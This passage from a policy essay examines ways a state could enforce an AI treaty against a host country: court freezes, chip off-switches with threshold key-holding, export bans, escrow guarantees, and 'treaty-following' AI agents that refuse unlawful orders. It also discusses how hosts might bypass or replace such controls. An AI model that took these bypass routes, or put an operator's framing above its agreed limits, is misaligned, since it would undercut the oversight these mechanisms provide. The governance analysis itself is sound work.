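The two countries' courts have since issued competing orders. A Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €274 million, at the request of its owner, Wingtech, which is suing for roughly €1 billion (Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026)). In November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China,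 according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials the Dutch court appointed are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). The asset freeze gives Wingtech something to bargain with, but it has not restored Wingtech's control of the company.

P could ask its own courts for a similar freeze if P's fund had a claim against C. A court freeze would be easier to defend than a government seizure, which P would have to justify as a countermeasure and keep reversible. P could avoid most of the legal risk by writing its rights into the original agreement for the site. For example, C could grant P an option to take over the building and chips at their depreciated cost if C's service stops for longer than an agreed period. P would then be exercising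 a contractual right, although C might still challenge the price.

### Keys that several countries share

Bostrom's other suggestion was a set of shared cryptographic keys. If the countries used theirs to send an "off" command, it might never arrive, because H can disconnect the machines from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission:

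1. A small circuit inside the chip generates a random number and sends it to the key-holders.
2. They return a signed licence that works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work.

Petrie would put thousands of these circuits in every chip, each responsible for a simple but necessary task such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. On an H100, 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the chip's area.

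Suppose nine countries, including H and P, each hold a key, and C's machines need four signed messages a week. If five countries withhold their messages, the other four can still keep the machines running, so six must withhold to stop them. In general, if there are *n* key-holders and the machines need *k* messages, stopping them takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

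If C exceeds the training limit, P therefore needs five other governments to join it in refusing to sign. Once six countries refuse, the run stops when the last licences expire. P has to prove its case to those five governments, but not to a tribunal. H needs three allies to keep the run going and could probably find them by offering access to the finished model.

Raising the threshold makes it harder for H to continue alone, but it also means fewer countries are needed to stop the machines for a bad reason. The last column below assumes that each country independently fails to sign in one week out of twenty because of a technical fault or a domestic political crisis.

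| Messages needed, out of nine | Refusals that stop the machines | Allies H needs to keep running | Chance of an accidental stop in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | Practically none |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | About 1 in a million |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | About 1 in 120 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | More than 1 in 3 |

With a threshold of nine, P could stop a forbidden run alone by withholding its signature. But each of the others could do the same, or demand free access or an unrelated trade concession in return for signing. The chips would stop whether the refusal was justified or was blackmail. Longer licences would prevent most accidental stops, but they would also give a forbidden run more time to finish.

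Aarne and Petrie identify a more dangerous kind of blackmail, in which a country that had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign new permissions. They suggest letting some fraction of the key-holders, such as a majority, extend the existing permissions while the parties negotiate. But a few countries might secretly extend the permissions to keep working under the old rules after everyone had agreed to tighten them.

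In breach two, the keys could stop H from using C's chips after the takeover, but they could also shut down the service to P's hospitals. Aarne and Petrie discuss a fallback that would always allow certain work, such as running models the authorities had already approved as safe. They think this would be very hard to build into early versions. A simpler arrangement would put the locks only on the clusters that C uses for research and training. This would keep the hospitals' service running, but H could also keep using C's existing models.

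Forethought's plan offers a different kind of veto by dividing the key to the model weights among the nine founders, any four of whom could block the unlocking by refusing to take part. This veto protects the founders until the weights are unlocked for use, whereas an expiring licence lets them change their minds later. If H obtained a readable copy of the weights after the first unlocking, the divided key would no longer restrain it.

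No AI chip yet contains Petrie's off-switch. Petrie notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older chips takes even longer. A version that relies on firmware and the security hardware in existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to attack physically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the overview of a broader proposal for chips that can prove how their owners use them, likewise says that early versions may have to compromise on security.

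H would also be an unusually capable attacker. Petrie's design is mainly meant to resist a private group with about $1 billion, and Petrie treats a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious test. If H is the United States, its companies design most of the chips, so P would worry about hidden flaws. Inspectors could take some finished devices apart. Checking one in a thousand at random would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs each build a security processor, and that the machine lock if the two disagree.

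Until such chips exist, governments can cut the power to data centres instead. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers so that an emergency shutdown doesn't also disable unrelated services. P can cut the power only at sites on its own territory, so for now the location of the data centres matters more than any key.

P may lawfully withhold its message if the treaty leaves each key-holder free to decide. If the treaty instead obliges members to sign unless there has been a breach, an unfounded refusal is itself a breach, and P could owe compensation for the idle chips.

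### Chips, equipment and trade

A few companies could stop the supply of new AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips are another bottleneck. The paper concludes that governments could halt production entirely if tracking failed, because there are so few factories. It considers only whether this is technically possible, not whether governments would agree to it.

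An embargo would be too slow to stop a training run that had already begun, since C's existing chips would keep working. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. On that trend, cutting H off for ten months would leave it with roughly half the computing power it would otherwise have had. This would matter in a long race but would not help P's hospitals.

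The United States could also retaliate by stopping the Netherlands from building more of ASML's machines, which use light sources made in San Diego. In 2019, American pressure led the Dutch government to block the sale of such a machine to China. The Netherlands would have a better chance if it acted with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but all three rely on the United States for their defence. Smuggling is another problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips already have no known owner.

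Forethought lists other threats that partners could make before joining a project. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI, close their markets to it, or supply China instead. Forethought argues that these threats may not have to be very credible if the partners ask for terms that disadvantage the United States only slightly.

Refusing to sell is usually easier to justify than seizing property, because general international law does not require countries to trade. H could challenge an export ban at the WTO, but the exporting country could invoke the security exception, as the United States has done for its own measures. A clause in the AI treaty allowing such bans could remove the remaining legal doubt among its parties.

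A treaty can also restrict trade with countries that stay outside. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned imports of those chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-party could be exempted if it showed that it was meeting the treaty's limits. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer suppliers and customers, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The trade bans were part of the reason, along with a fund that paid many of the developing countries' costs and the substitutes manufacturers had found for the chemicals.

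The Protocol also allows action against members. Its list of possible responses to non-compliance includes suspending a party's trade rights, and in 1995 the parties limited Russia's exports of the chemicals after Russia said it would miss a deadline. An AI treaty could suspend H's right to buy chips or equipment in the same way.

But the United States helped lead the ozone negotiations, and its chemical industry came to support controls. In AI, members that stopped trading with the United States would lose access to much of what they wanted to buy. Trade restrictions would work best against small countries, perhaps including P. Under Forethought's plan, countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade, and H would have the most votes in deciding which countries those are.

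Chip-producing states might gain more by attaching conditions to their exports than by stopping them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which these states would require security features in the latest chips. One option is multiparty control, which it calls "akin to distributing a veto". To get a veto, P would need to be a supplier or have an ally that is one. The suppliers would also have to require these features before H built up a large stock of chips without them.

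### Money held in advance

The account that Iran funded in 1981 paid American claimants only after a tribunal had decided their claims. P could be paid sooner through a demand guarantee. In large construction contracts, where these guarantees are common, a bank promises to pay the customer when the customer presents certain documents, and the builder and the customer can dispute fault afterwards. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's standard rules, the bank has five business days to check the documents.

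H could buy such a guarantee from a bank in a third country. The bank would pay P if an independent engineer certified that C's service to the hospitals had been off for longer than the treaty allowed. Alternatively, H could place the money in escrow with a neutral institution, which would hold it until one side met agreed conditions. The Bank for International Settlements would be a good choice, because its charter's protection from seizure also covers deposits. If H is the United States, the deposit should not be in dollars, since most dollar payments pass through American banks.

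These arrangements work best when the condition is easy to measure. Jamaica received the full $150 million from a World Bank catastrophe bond after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, without waiting for a damage assessment, because the storm's path and air pressure met agreed values. An engineer could measure a loss of service almost as easily. A breach of the training limit is much harder to establish, so P would have to wait for inspectors or a technical panel, and H might prevent them from reaching a finding.

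A deposit is unlikely to stop a determined host. If H expects to gain $50 billion by taking over C, it could accept losing a $5 billion deposit. For P, the deposit is more like insurance. An honest host would lose little, because it could keep the interest and recover the deposit when the agreement ended. P could collect lawfully and without breaking any promise to H. But the certifier would need protection from pressure by both governments, and P should have to repay the money if it obtained the certificate by fraud.

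### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the restraint into H's own AI systems. The article predicts that states will use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for military, economic and intelligence work. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions unless they violated a particular treaty. If H had promised P access in that treaty and then told the agent to cut off the hospitals, the agent would refuse.

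The agent would first have to interpret the treaty. It could apply the Vienna Convention's general rules, which rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. The parties could also write special rules of interpretation and appoint an arbitral body or court for disputed questions. The paper treats these approaches as complementary. Under its proposal, an updated reading of the ILC Articles would make the state that deploys an agent responsible for the agent's actions, and the agent would not need to be a legal person.

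Even a simple limit could be hard to interpret. Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and H asks an agent to train two models with 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each and then merge them. Neither run exceeds the limit, but together they use almost twice the permitted amount. Given the treaty's purpose, the agent should probably refuse, but H would point to the literal wording. If H had trained the agent, H could have trained it to prefer that reading. An outside body could decide which reading is right, but then P would again have to wait for a ruling.

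Security exceptions cause a similar problem. If the treaty lets H decide whether its security is at stake, an agent that follows the treaty would have to accept H's decision. H could also lie to the agent, for instance by saying that P had already agreed to the cut-off.

The proposal also has a large gap for P. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work. C's engineers could therefore start a forbidden run with ordinary software. In breach two, H could replace a disobedient agent with another model or a civil servant. P would have to verify which agents H was using throughout its government, including its intelligence services. The article suggests that treaty-following agents could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, but checking that H used them could be just as intrusive.

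Despite these problems, the idea has one legal advantage. An agent that declines to break a treaty does nothing to H's property or trade, so P would have no countermeasure to justify. Such agents could also slow a breach that H wanted to carry out quickly, if H depended on them and could not easily replace them.

### Would the host agree?

H may reject any arrangement strong enough to restrain it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" kill switches that all the founders could use, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips and the other eight founders split the rest equally, each of the eight could destroy about 6% of the project's computing power. Together they could destroy half,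 but the United States would keep the other half and possibly the model.

A simple model by Aarne and Petrie helps show when a host might accept more. They value an agreement that preserves the current balance of power at 1. In their example, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If there is a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and H would otherwise win with probability *p*, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, so H should prefer the agreement unless *p* is above about 74%.

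Suppose H puts its chance of winning at 60% when the negotiations begin. Racing is worth 0.81, so H signs. Two years later, C's progress has raised the chance to 90%. Racing is now worth about 1.22, and H has a reason to break the agreement. If shared keys would reduce H's chance of winning after a breach to 50%, racing is worth 0.68 and H stays. But a host that already had a 90% chance before the negotiations would do better not to join. Shared keys can therefore hold a host to an agreement only if it accepts them before it is confident of winning.

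A host that was still uncertain would also prefer an agreement without keys, since it could leave if its prospects improved. But its partners would expect this and might refuse to restrain their own companies or supply chips unless H accepted some constraint. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Aarne and Petrie designed it for two rival blocs rather than a powerful host and a dependent customer. P would have to join a group of countries whose cooperation H needed.

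H could reasonably fear that this group would misuse its power. Aarne and Petrie note that major states would probably insist on a veto over new rules, because other states might otherwise use the rules to force them to share technology. Some countries would consider such pressure a fair way to spread the benefits of AI, but H would consider it extortion, particularly if its companies had obeyed every limit.

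The treaty could discourage misuse by making countries that withhold their signatures share the cost of the idle chips, and by restarting the machines after thirty days unless a technical panel found the complaint credible. H would then know that no group could keep its machines idle indefinitely without a credible complaint. But if the panel needed forty days to examine C's records, a forbidden run could resume before the panel decided.
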